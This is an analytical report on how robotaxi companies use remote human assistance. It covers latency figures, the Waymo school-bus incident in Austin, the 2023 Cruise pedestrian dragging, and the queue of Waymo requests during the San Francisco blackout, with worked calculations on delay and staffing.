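In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Aurora operates driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox operate or test passenger vehicles. The first of the published replies is Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, combines the replies with later correspondence from the companies.

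### One request, step by step

Waymo's letter contains the most detailed account of a request:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle it may have to drive around, and sends a request. It may do so even if it could confidently proceed alone.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of task.
3. The car remains in control, and its software keeps working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases, it finds its own solution before the agent replies.
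4. Otherwise, the agent answers a question or suggests a path.
5. The software compares the advice with what the car's sensors show at that moment. It can follow the advice, delay it or reject it.
6. The agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which can come from any car.

In one of Waymo's examples, a remote agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

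A Motional car may send its own plan with a request for remote help. For example, if it meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and proposes what to do next. The remote agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blockage. Motional says the car will still not proceed if it detects an object in its path.

The car also needs a safe response if nobody answers. Aurora requires that an unanswered request not affect a truck's safety, so the truck would, for example, pull off the motorway.

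In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021), Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues point out that SAE, the engineering body whose definitions the industry uses, sets no real-time requirement for remote assistance, because the car performs the whole driving task itself. They argue that under the SAE definition a remote assistant cannot tell the car what an object is, because recognising objects is part of the driving task.

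### Delay, authority and lost links

The table combines the letters with the figures that the companies later gave to Markey's office.

| Company | Reported delay | What the person may do | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median one way: 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Answer questions, suggest paths, prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | The car drives on until it can pull over |
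| May Mobility | Usually 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's proposals | No details |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Assess the scene, suggest a path | The car can pull over by itself |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Approve or suggest a plan, direct the car to move or stop | The car makes a controlled stop |
| Nuro | 200 ms one way | Give limited, structured advice | The car brings itself to a safe state |
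| Tesla | No figure | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | No details |
| Aurora | No figure | Give advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway |

These delays are hard to compare because the companies used different measures. A median doesn't show how slow the slowest messages were. The two worst-case figures may not cover long stalls like those that Fezeu and colleagues measured.

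Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows remote driving. Its operators may take direct control as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for staff to reach it. Tesla says in one part of its letter that they can do this only at 2 mph or less, and in another that the car must be stationary. They can then drive at up to 10 mph, or 16 km/h. With the intervention time of 0.83 to 1.33 s from the earlier worked example, a car at that speed would travel 3.7 to 5.9 m before it began to brake. The cap is below the 20 km/h that Testouri and colleagues considered safe, but that conclusion depended on their own system's measured delay. Tesla published no delay figure, although delay matters most when a person is driving.

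Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. At that speed, the car would travel only 0.7 to 1.2 m during the same intervention time. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### Milliseconds to transmit, seconds to answer

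The delays in the table cover transmission but not the time it takes to find a free agent or for the agent to understand the scene and respond. Waymo says only that the average total is "a matter of seconds".

Suppose the total wait is 10 s. If messages take the median time in each direction, transmission accounts for 0.3 s with an agent in the US and 0.5 s with one abroad. Moving the agent to the US would therefore shorten the wait by 2%.

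A stationary car can usually afford to wait, but the scene may change before the advice arrives. The age of the agent's information when it reaches the car is

age = uplink + time since the agent last checked the scene + downlink

If the agent takes 1 s to enter an answer after last checking the picture, the answer is based on information that is 1.3 s old when it reaches the car from a US centre, or 1.5 s old from abroad. A cyclist at 5 m/s travels 6.5 or 7.5 m in that time, so the car has to check the path again in either case.

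Waymo and Markey's office disagree about how much distance contributes to the delay. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters far more, since its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The office answers that the delay for agents in the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so 1,000 miles (1,600 km) adds only 8 ms. The roughly 12,000 km to the Philippines adds about 60 ms, more than half of the 100 ms difference.

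### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. The company's letter of the same day puts the fleet at over 3,000. That makes about 43 cars per agent, but an agent watches no cars until a request arrives, then deals with one and returns to the pool. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which deals with police and arranges towing, among other tasks.

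Sharing requests among agents greatly shortens waiting times. Suppose that cars drive for an average of 25 minutes between requests, each request takes an average of 30 s of an agent's time, and both times vary randomly as in the earlier queueing example. If each agent served a fixed group of 43 cars, a car would wait almost 90 s on average for help to begin. If 70 agents shared the requests of all 3,000 cars, the average wait would be well under a second, because a car would wait only when all 70 agents were busy.

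This calculation assumes that every agent can handle every request, although Waymo's certificates limit which requests each agent can answer. It also leaves out events such as the San Francisco blackout, as did the earlier queueing example. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet as well as answer requests, and the company says it reduces the number of available robotaxis when those staff are too busy.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people. Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If each answer takes 30 s, 70 fully occupied agents could give 8,400 answers an hour, or about 3.5 per trip. The actual rate could be anywhere from almost zero to that maximum.

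The fleet has grown since February. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), a copy of a US recall record from May, lists 3,791 Waymo vehicles. If the number of agents had stayed at 70, the ratio would have risen to about 54 vehicles per agent.

### What the companies withheld

None of the seven companies disclosed how often people help their vehicles. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The mix of problems has changed, but without totals we cannot tell whether people help Motional's vehicles less often.

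Waymo and May Mobility also kept confidential any events to which remote assistance had contributed and internal rules such as the number of vehicles per agent. Motional said remote assistance had played no part in any crash or near miss. Zoox referred to its public crash reports.

Waymo argues that disclosure would help its competitors, and that the number of requests is not material because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. The second argument is reasonable, since a request that the car resolves alone is weak evidence that it depends on people. But the argument does not apply to the number of answers the cars followed, or to how many of those answers were wrong.

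### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car followed a wrong answer from remote assistance and passed a school bus that was loading students. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account, based partly on video, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms, which are stop signs that swing out from its side. Texas law requires drivers in both directions on this undivided road to stop.

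The Waymo car, heading east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

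The car was stationary and could have waited longer, so it had reached a slow boundary. The NTSB does not give the agent's response time, but nothing in its account suggests that a physical deadline forced a quick answer. **Enough time to answer does not guarantee a correct answer.**

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence could explain the mistake. Transmission delay is an unlikely cause, because the bus's signals were active before the car sent its question and the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived. A picture half a second old should have shown much the same scene, though the picture may have been frozen or unclear. The agent was in the US, so was not one of Waymo's overseas staff, but the NTSB has not reported what licence the agent held.

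Other explanations are plausible but unconfirmed. The question combined two points, so a "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent may also have seen other traffic passing and assumed the bus was not loading. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage quick answers, but there is no evidence that this happened here.

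### Why the car's check did not catch the error

When an agent suggests a path, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect, as it did with the cyclist. In Austin, the car requested information from the agent because its software could not determine the answer with confidence, and checking the same camera images again might not have resolved that uncertainty. The road past the bus may also have been clear. If so, a collision check would have found nothing wrong, even though the law requires drivers to stop because a child could step out at any moment.

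A wrong "no" was also much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", which would have cost the car a short wait. Suppose the software had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals were active would still be

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

A car that used both pieces of evidence would stay where it was. A second, independent "no" would reduce the chance to about 0.4%. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake, so the car might do better to wait for a clearer view.

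### Earlier failures and later findings

Waymo's cars had already passed school buses because of a software fault that did not depend on a human giving a wrong answer. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that cars sometimes stopped for a bus, then moved off because they calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025.

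The January violation came eight weeks after the repair. The car's own decisions caused the earlier violations, but in January the car stopped correctly and then drove on because of a person's answer.

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that he was confident its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a long-standing researcher on self-driving safety, estimates that the cars violate the rules perhaps ten times as often as people do, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Settling the disagreement would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

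The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the result in early 2027. It has not yet determined a probable cause, and its recommendations will not be binding.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so it is too early to attribute them to remote assistance.

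### Should advice have a latency limit?

The companies argue that latency matters much less for advice than for remote driving because the car avoids collisions by itself, can stop without help, and checks each suggestion before acting on it. Zoox says its staff never have to respond in real time to prevent a collision, and that the car would not act on outdated advice that conflicts with reality. If all of this holds, a slow answer delays the car without creating danger.

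Markey's office replies that dangerous situations can develop within tenths of a second, and that without a common rule each company sets its own safety threshold. It wants clear federal benchmarks, but acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. The 300 ms figure it cites comes from a remote driving experiment by Neumeier and colleagues.

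The Office also argues that the companies concede that latency matters by making their cars pull over when the connection is poor. Pulling over shows that a car may need people to continue its trip, but not that it needs them to stop safely. The Office has a stronger argument when it questions whether a car can always reach a safe place on its own. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for cars that have stopped in a lane of a fast road, and Tesla allows remote driving partly for cars in bad positions.

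The Austin event weakens the companies' claim in a different way, by showing that a car can act on wrong advice. Transmission delay probably did not cause that error, but it can make correct advice outdated before it reaches the car. If an agent correctly reports that a bus's signals are off and the driver switches them on a second later, the car needs to detect the change itself. A car that could not detect wrong advice in Austin might also fail to detect outdated advice.

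A limit on the age of the information would address this problem more directly than a limit on average latency. Each answer could expire a set time after the camera took the picture it was based on, sooner for a traffic signal than for a closed road. The limit would then cover the agent's thinking time as well as transmission time. May Mobility says its system already blocks expired commands, but it has not published how long commands remain valid.

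Experiments could show whether a limit on delay is necessary and how strict it should be. A company could replay recorded requests in a simulator, delay the answers by 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10 s, and count how often the car did something unsafe. If the count stayed flat as the delay grew, that would support the companies' claim. If it rose beyond a certain delay, regulators would have a basis for a limit.

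A second experiment could give the software deliberately wrong answers and measure how many it rejected, with separate results for suggested paths and for facts such as the state of a bus's signals. If the software rejected all of 3,000 wrong answers, the true failure rate for similar errors would be below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Waymo says it checks that its cars refuse unsafe paths with every software release, but it has not published a rejection rate. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025. Waymo says the audit covered training, working practices and whether the work met the definition of assistance.

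Simulations would also need checking against results from the road. Companies could report how many answers their cars followed per million miles, how many of those were wrong, and the slowest 1% of response times. Without these reports, outsiders may learn of an error only by chance. Investigators were able to reconstruct the Austin event partly because the school bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms.

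## What the car does after a collision: Cruise in 2023, Waymo in 2026

In Austin, the Waymo car stopped and requested human input before it drove on. On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped for a twentieth of a second, then pulled over without requesting human input, dragging her about 6 m underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

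The fullest account is in documents that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. They contain an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both hired by Cruise. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the appendix is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

### The collision, second by second

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

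The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her. They come from Exponent and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines the timelines in the two reports.

| Time | On the street | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h without braking | Nobody is watching the car continuously |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | |
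| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h | |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 s | It stops | |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion | |
| Within 5 s | The car is still pulling over | Staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins a stop | |
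| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest with her underneath | |
| 2 min | A bystander's emergency call reaches dispatchers | |
| 8 min | Emergency responders are at the scene | Responders speak to staff through the car and ask them to keep it still |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking at −0.78 s, the moment she landed in its lane. Yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because braking at the Nissan's impact would have left about 2 s to spare. A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent estimates that drivers take 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car then needed more than 1 s to brake.

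### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop, in which the car stayed where it was, and pulling over out of traffic. Exponent describes how it made the choice:

1. It detected that something had touched the car.
2. It sorted the object into one of two groups, large objects such as motor vehicles, or vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. Anything it could not identify went into the second group.
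3. It worked out whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, using the object's tracked position just before contact.
4. It estimated the severity from this information and selected a response.

The software got the first two steps right. It stopped tracking the object as a pedestrian 0.3 s before impact, but this did not affect its response because it treated unidentified objects as vulnerable road users.

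The third step failed. The pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car, where the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This gave the collision a lower severity rating, and the car was programmed to pull over at that rating.

A second error then made the car move. It was already in the outermost lane, which would have been an acceptable place to stop, but its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact.

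The software reacted within two seconds, much faster than a remote supervisor could have assessed the scene. A faster reaction would not have helped, because the software had the pedestrian's position wrong. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, navigation estimates similarly kept arriving on time but were wrong.

The software did not recognise that she was under the car during the second movement either. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body had made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car could otherwise have continued for up to 30 m to find a place to pull over.

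Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term, as the industry defines it, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that makes the risk as low as possible. A car parked at the roadside is usually safer than one stopped in a lane, but pulling over is dangerous if someone is under the car. Koopman argues that the car should not move until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under it.

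### What the remote staff could have done

No human could have intervened in the 0.05 s between the first stop and the second movement. A supervisor would have had 1.83 s from the impact to tell the car to stay put. Someone who was already watching might just have managed this, since the intervention in the earlier worked example takes 0.83 to 1.33 s. But that would have required someone to watch this car continuously, and Cruise's staff connected only after the collision.

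If they connected at 5 s, a stop command would have taken effect at 5.8 s at the earliest, when the car was beginning to stop by itself. A command to brake hard might still have shortened the last part of the dragging, because the car took another 3 s to come to rest. This assumes someone understood the scene at once from slightly delayed video.

The evidence conflicts on whether remote staff connected before the car moved. Luu, who transcribed internal messages from the investigation, quotes an engineer who wrote that the first remote session showed the car standing beside the Nissan and then driving forward. A senior manager wrote that the car had moved before the staff connected. Delayed or recorded video could explain the difference, because staff who connected after the car moved could still have seen it start moving.

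One remote staff member later said they had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and had seen and heard "the bumps". Another said the car "was already pulling over". Both statements come from notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week after the collision. Quinn Emanuel could not check them, because one staff member declined an interview and the other did not reply.

Quinn Emanuel also cites a Cruise engineer's explanation that the remote staff had described the accident as a minor collision, and that the car was designed to respond to this by pulling over. Their description cannot have caused the second movement, because the software had chosen to pull over within 1.83 s, before anyone in Arizona could have assessed the collision.

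Remote staff could do more once the car had stopped. Koopman found no indication that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them. The remote staff also had information that Cruise needed that night. More than six hours passed before an engineer used data from the remote assistance centre to work out that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told colleagues.

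By that morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise tried to show regulators the full video, but internet problems probably kept some of them from seeing the second movement, and Cruise did not point it out. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

### The recall

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise says the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. The remedy was an update to the collision detection software. Cruise says that with this update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The company had installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in driverless cars before they returned to service.

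The claim is plausible for this collision, but better classification would not protect people from every such error. A car that decides for itself whether to move could misjudge a different impact, such as one that leaves a cyclist caught behind the front wheel. To cover unforeseen errors, the car needs a safe response for when it cannot tell what happened.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

A Waymo car responded differently after hitting a nine-year-old child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at a school and was travelling at 27 km/h with nobody inside. The child got out of a car queued on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between two vehicles.

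The Waymo car braked but hit the child near its right headlight. The child fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. The car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

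This is a better sequence than the one in San Francisco, but the collisions were very different. The Santa Monica collision happened in daylight, and no other vehicle had hit the child first. The child had walked clear of the car, which made the agent's decision much easier. The event does not show how a Waymo car would respond to a person underneath it.

The preliminary account also doesn't establish whether the car needed the agent's permission to move or would eventually have pulled over by itself. As of September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA opened its own evaluation five days after the collision.

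### Holding still until a person permits movement

Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Requiring approval would work like the manual reset in a factory cell.

As a simple condition, the rule could be

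hold still = possible contact with a person, and no human has confirmed that everyone is clear

The rule needs less information than Cruise's software did. It depends only on whether the car might have hit a person, not on the side or severity of the impact. Cruise's software had already detected contact with an object that it classed as a vulnerable road user, so the rule would have kept the car still even though the software had wrongly identified a side impact and the map contained an error.

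Remote staff have time for this decision because the car has reached a slow boundary, but they may still get it wrong, as the agent in the Austin case did. After a collision, an agent should therefore have to find the injured person on camera and confirm that they are clear of the car. Seeing an empty road is not enough, because the person may be under the car.

It is uncertain how well remote staff can make this check. NHTSA asked Cruise whether its remote staff and its sensors could each detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and a Cruise engineer answered yes to both. The answer about the sensors was misleading at best, since the software had failed to track her legs when they were visible. If the remote agent cannot find the person, the car has to wait until someone on the scene looks underneath. In San Francisco, responders arrived within about 8 minutes, and Cruise's own support staff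 within 10 to 15.

### What holding still would cost

A stationary car can block traffic, including fire engines and ambulances. Smart Cities Dive reports complaints about stranded Cruise cars and interference with emergency vehicles almost from the start of the service. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly.

The cost of a short wait is small compared with the harm of dragging someone. Let *p* be the probability that moving the car would injure a person, *H* the harm if it did, and *c* the cost of waiting. The car should hold still if

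p × H > c

Suppose a 30 s wait delays 20 people, for a total of 10 minutes. If preventing one such injury is worth a million minutes of delay (about two years), the car should wait whenever the probability that waiting prevents such an injury is above 1 in 100,000. After an unexplained impact with something that might have been a person, the probability is almost certainly higher than that.

Real collisions with pedestrians are also rare. The one in San Francisco was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, so most of the blocked traffic would come from false alarms, such as bumps caused by potholes or debris. If 1,000 cars each drove 12 hours a day and had one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, the fleet would make 12 unnecessary stops a day. These stops would block lanes for a total of 6 minutes a day if staff cleared each car in 30 seconds, or 2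 hours if someone had to visit each car and this took 10 minutes.

False alarms are more dangerous if they make a moving car brake. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, which concerns a different fault, warns that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision by a closely following vehicle. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence that the car has hit someone before it brakes hard than before it stays stopped. Even weak evidence may justify a short wait if the car is already stationary.

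On a fast road, waiting can be dangerous. If drivers need 1.5 s to react to a surprise and then brake at 6 m/s², they need about 27 m to stop from 40 km/h but 124 m from 110 km/h. A driver who notices the stationary car from closer than that will hit it unless there is room to steer around it. The impact could push the car over the person it was protecting.

A single rule for all roads would therefore be hard to justify. If the car has hit only another vehicle and can move safely, it should usually leave a fast lane without waiting for permission. If a person may be underneath, moving could injure them immediately, while the danger from other traffic depends on how visible the car is and how soon help arrives. In that case, the car could stay put, switch on its hazard lights and alert the remote staff, who would call emergency services and ask police to stop traffic.

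Designers also have to decide what the car does if nobody answers. If an ordinary request for advice times out, the car can pull over. After a collision that may have injured someone, pulling over would repeat the Cruise car's second movement after a delay. A safer default would be to escalate the call to other staff and the emergency services, and keep the car still unless there is an immediate danger, such as a fire or an approaching train.

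The automatic protection can stay on after the car gets permission to move. The car could move off at walking pace and stop at the first unexpected resistance. In San Francisco, the spinning wheel at 3.8 s was a sign of such resistance, but the car did not begin to stop until 2 s later. If the software had treated wheel slip just after a collision as a sign that a person might be trapped, it could have shortened the dragging without waiting for remote staff in Arizona.

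## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A car that waits for a person's permission to move can be stuck for a long time if nobody is free to answer. Fortune reports that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. Traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for remote assistance that the agents fell behind, and some cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes.

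### From the first dark signals to the return of service

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Before proceeding, the car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

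The timeline below draws on three sources. Waymo (2026) gave its own account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, quotes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive. Mission Local (2025) covered the public announcement.

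| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are dark, but the cars have no notable trouble with them | Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down | Waymo |
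| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor reports a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service and starts parking or recalling more cars | Waymo |
| Shortly after 7 p.m. | Waymo announces the suspension | Mission Local |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that "all locations are clear" | Mass Transit |
| Sunday afternoon | Waymo says its fleet is back on the roads | Mission Local |

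It is unclear who prompted the suspension. The mayor said he called Waymo and asked it to remove the cars, and Lightsource, which reposted a local news report, raises the possibility that Waymo acted only because he asked. He sent his first text nine minutes before the suspension, but the time of the call is not public. Either way, Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the surge began.

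### Company figures and city records

Waymo counted 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, workers had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops happened away from dark signals, because of congestion or other drivers' behaviour. It first withheld the number as a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports, but published it three weeks later.

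In the filing, this figure is the number of stops, an average of just under two per car. Both SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreport it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than one in four crossings would have involved a long wait.

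The city's records show more of the harm than Waymo's filing does. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency workers had to move by hand, so it leaves out any delay that ended without someone moving the car.

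The city examined these effects at a public hearing on 2 March 2026, but the explanation for the backlog still came from Waymo.

### Did the mobile network fail?

In the first days, many experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with the agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also raised the possibility of lost contact but labelled it speculation. He also suggested that agents may have been overloaded, or that the cars may have rejected their advice.

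Waymo's account describes a surge of requests but doesn't mention lost connections. A complete loss of communication is unlikely, because a request can reach the agents only if the car's link is working, but some cars could still have lost their connection where masts had no power. The late start of the trouble doesn't rule this out, because a mast running on a backup battery can fail hours into an outage.

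A stopped car looks the same from the street whether it has lost its connection or is waiting for an overloaded agent. The remedies differ, because more agents would not help a disconnected car and a second mobile network would not shorten the queue for agents. Waymo could show which problem caused each long stop by publishing when the request arrived, when an agent answered and whether the car was connected throughout.

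### Why average demand is a poor guide

Staffing for average demand works when cars get into difficulty independently. In the earlier example, with 25 minutes between each car's requests, the 3,000 cars would send about 118 requests a minute. That number would typically vary by about 11 in either direction, so agents who could answer 140 a minute would rarely fall far behind.

In a blackout, one cause affects every car in the area, so busy and quiet cars no longer balance out. The following figures are invented to show the effect. Suppose there are 70 agents, each answer takes 30 s, and a car drives for 2 minutes after an answer before it sends its next request. The agents can give

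70 / 0.5 = 140 answers per minute

If nobody has to wait, each car sends one request every 2.5 minutes: 2 minutes of driving plus 0.5 minutes for the answer. The largest number of cars the agents can serve without a sustained queue is therefore

140 × 2.5 = 350 cars

That is five cars per agent, which the fan-out formula also gives. With 25 minutes between requests from each car, the same 70 agents could serve 3,570 cars. The agents work at the same speed in both cases, but in the first, each car needs them about ten times as often.

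With 800 cars, the queue grows until the waiting itself holds new requests down to 140 a minute. If each request waits *W* minutes, then

800 / (2.5 + W) = 140

W = 800/140 − 2.5 = 3.2 minutes

At any moment, agents are dealing with 70 cars, 280 cars are driving and 450 are waiting. A fleet of 350 would also have 280 cars driving, so the other 450 only lengthen the queue. If driving times vary randomly, the queue reaches 95% of its full length in about 6 minutes.

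The delay can spread to other cities that share the same agents. Suppose another 2,200 cars in those cities still drive for 25 minutes between requests. With a single queue, cars in every city would wait about 8 minutes.

The real backlog was much smaller or briefer than in this example. The example would produce 1,593 stops of more than two minutes in about 11 minutes, while Waymo's cars took up to 11 hours to make that many.

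### Stopped cars in a junction

Stopping does little harm when a single car has an unclear view. But a car stopped in the middle of a junction can block several streams of traffic, while one parked at the kerb may block none. Smith has argued for four years that SAE should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a system that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not should arguably not count as level 4, the SAE level at which a car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

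The blockage can also spread. In the queue example, each request keeps a car stopped for 3.7 minutes, including the time taken to answer it. If 600 cars an hour use its lane, 37 arrive behind it in that time. At 7 m per car, they form a line about 260 m long, which could extend through the previous junction and block traffic there.

Some of the cars in that line may be robotaxis. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. If an agent answers the third car in a line first, that car still can't move until the two in front do. By then the answer may be out of date, and the car may have to send another request. If one answer in five were wasted this way, each car in the example would stand still for 5.1 minutes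 per crossing instead of 3.7.

Smith suggests that handling the queue poorly could cause such spiralling delays, especially if the system treats each car as independent. An agent who saw the whole junction could release the front car first.

Stopped cars also held up buses and fire engines, as city supervisor Bilal Mahmood pointed out at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Firefighters can phone Waymo to have a car moved, but KQED reports that they cannot always get through and that remote staff cannot always move the car. On the evening of the blackout, an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge had also slowed its hotline for emergency workers. These workers therefore had trouble telling the company which cars were doing the most harm.

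### Ways to prevent the backlog

**Fewer confirmation requests.** In the example, the agents could serve all 800 cars if each car drove for 5.2 minutes between requests instead of 2. William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by Mass Transit, argues that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without this extra check. But each skipped request removes a chance for a person to catch a mistake. Whether that matters depends on how often agents told a car not to proceed, and Waymo's published accounts do not give that figure.

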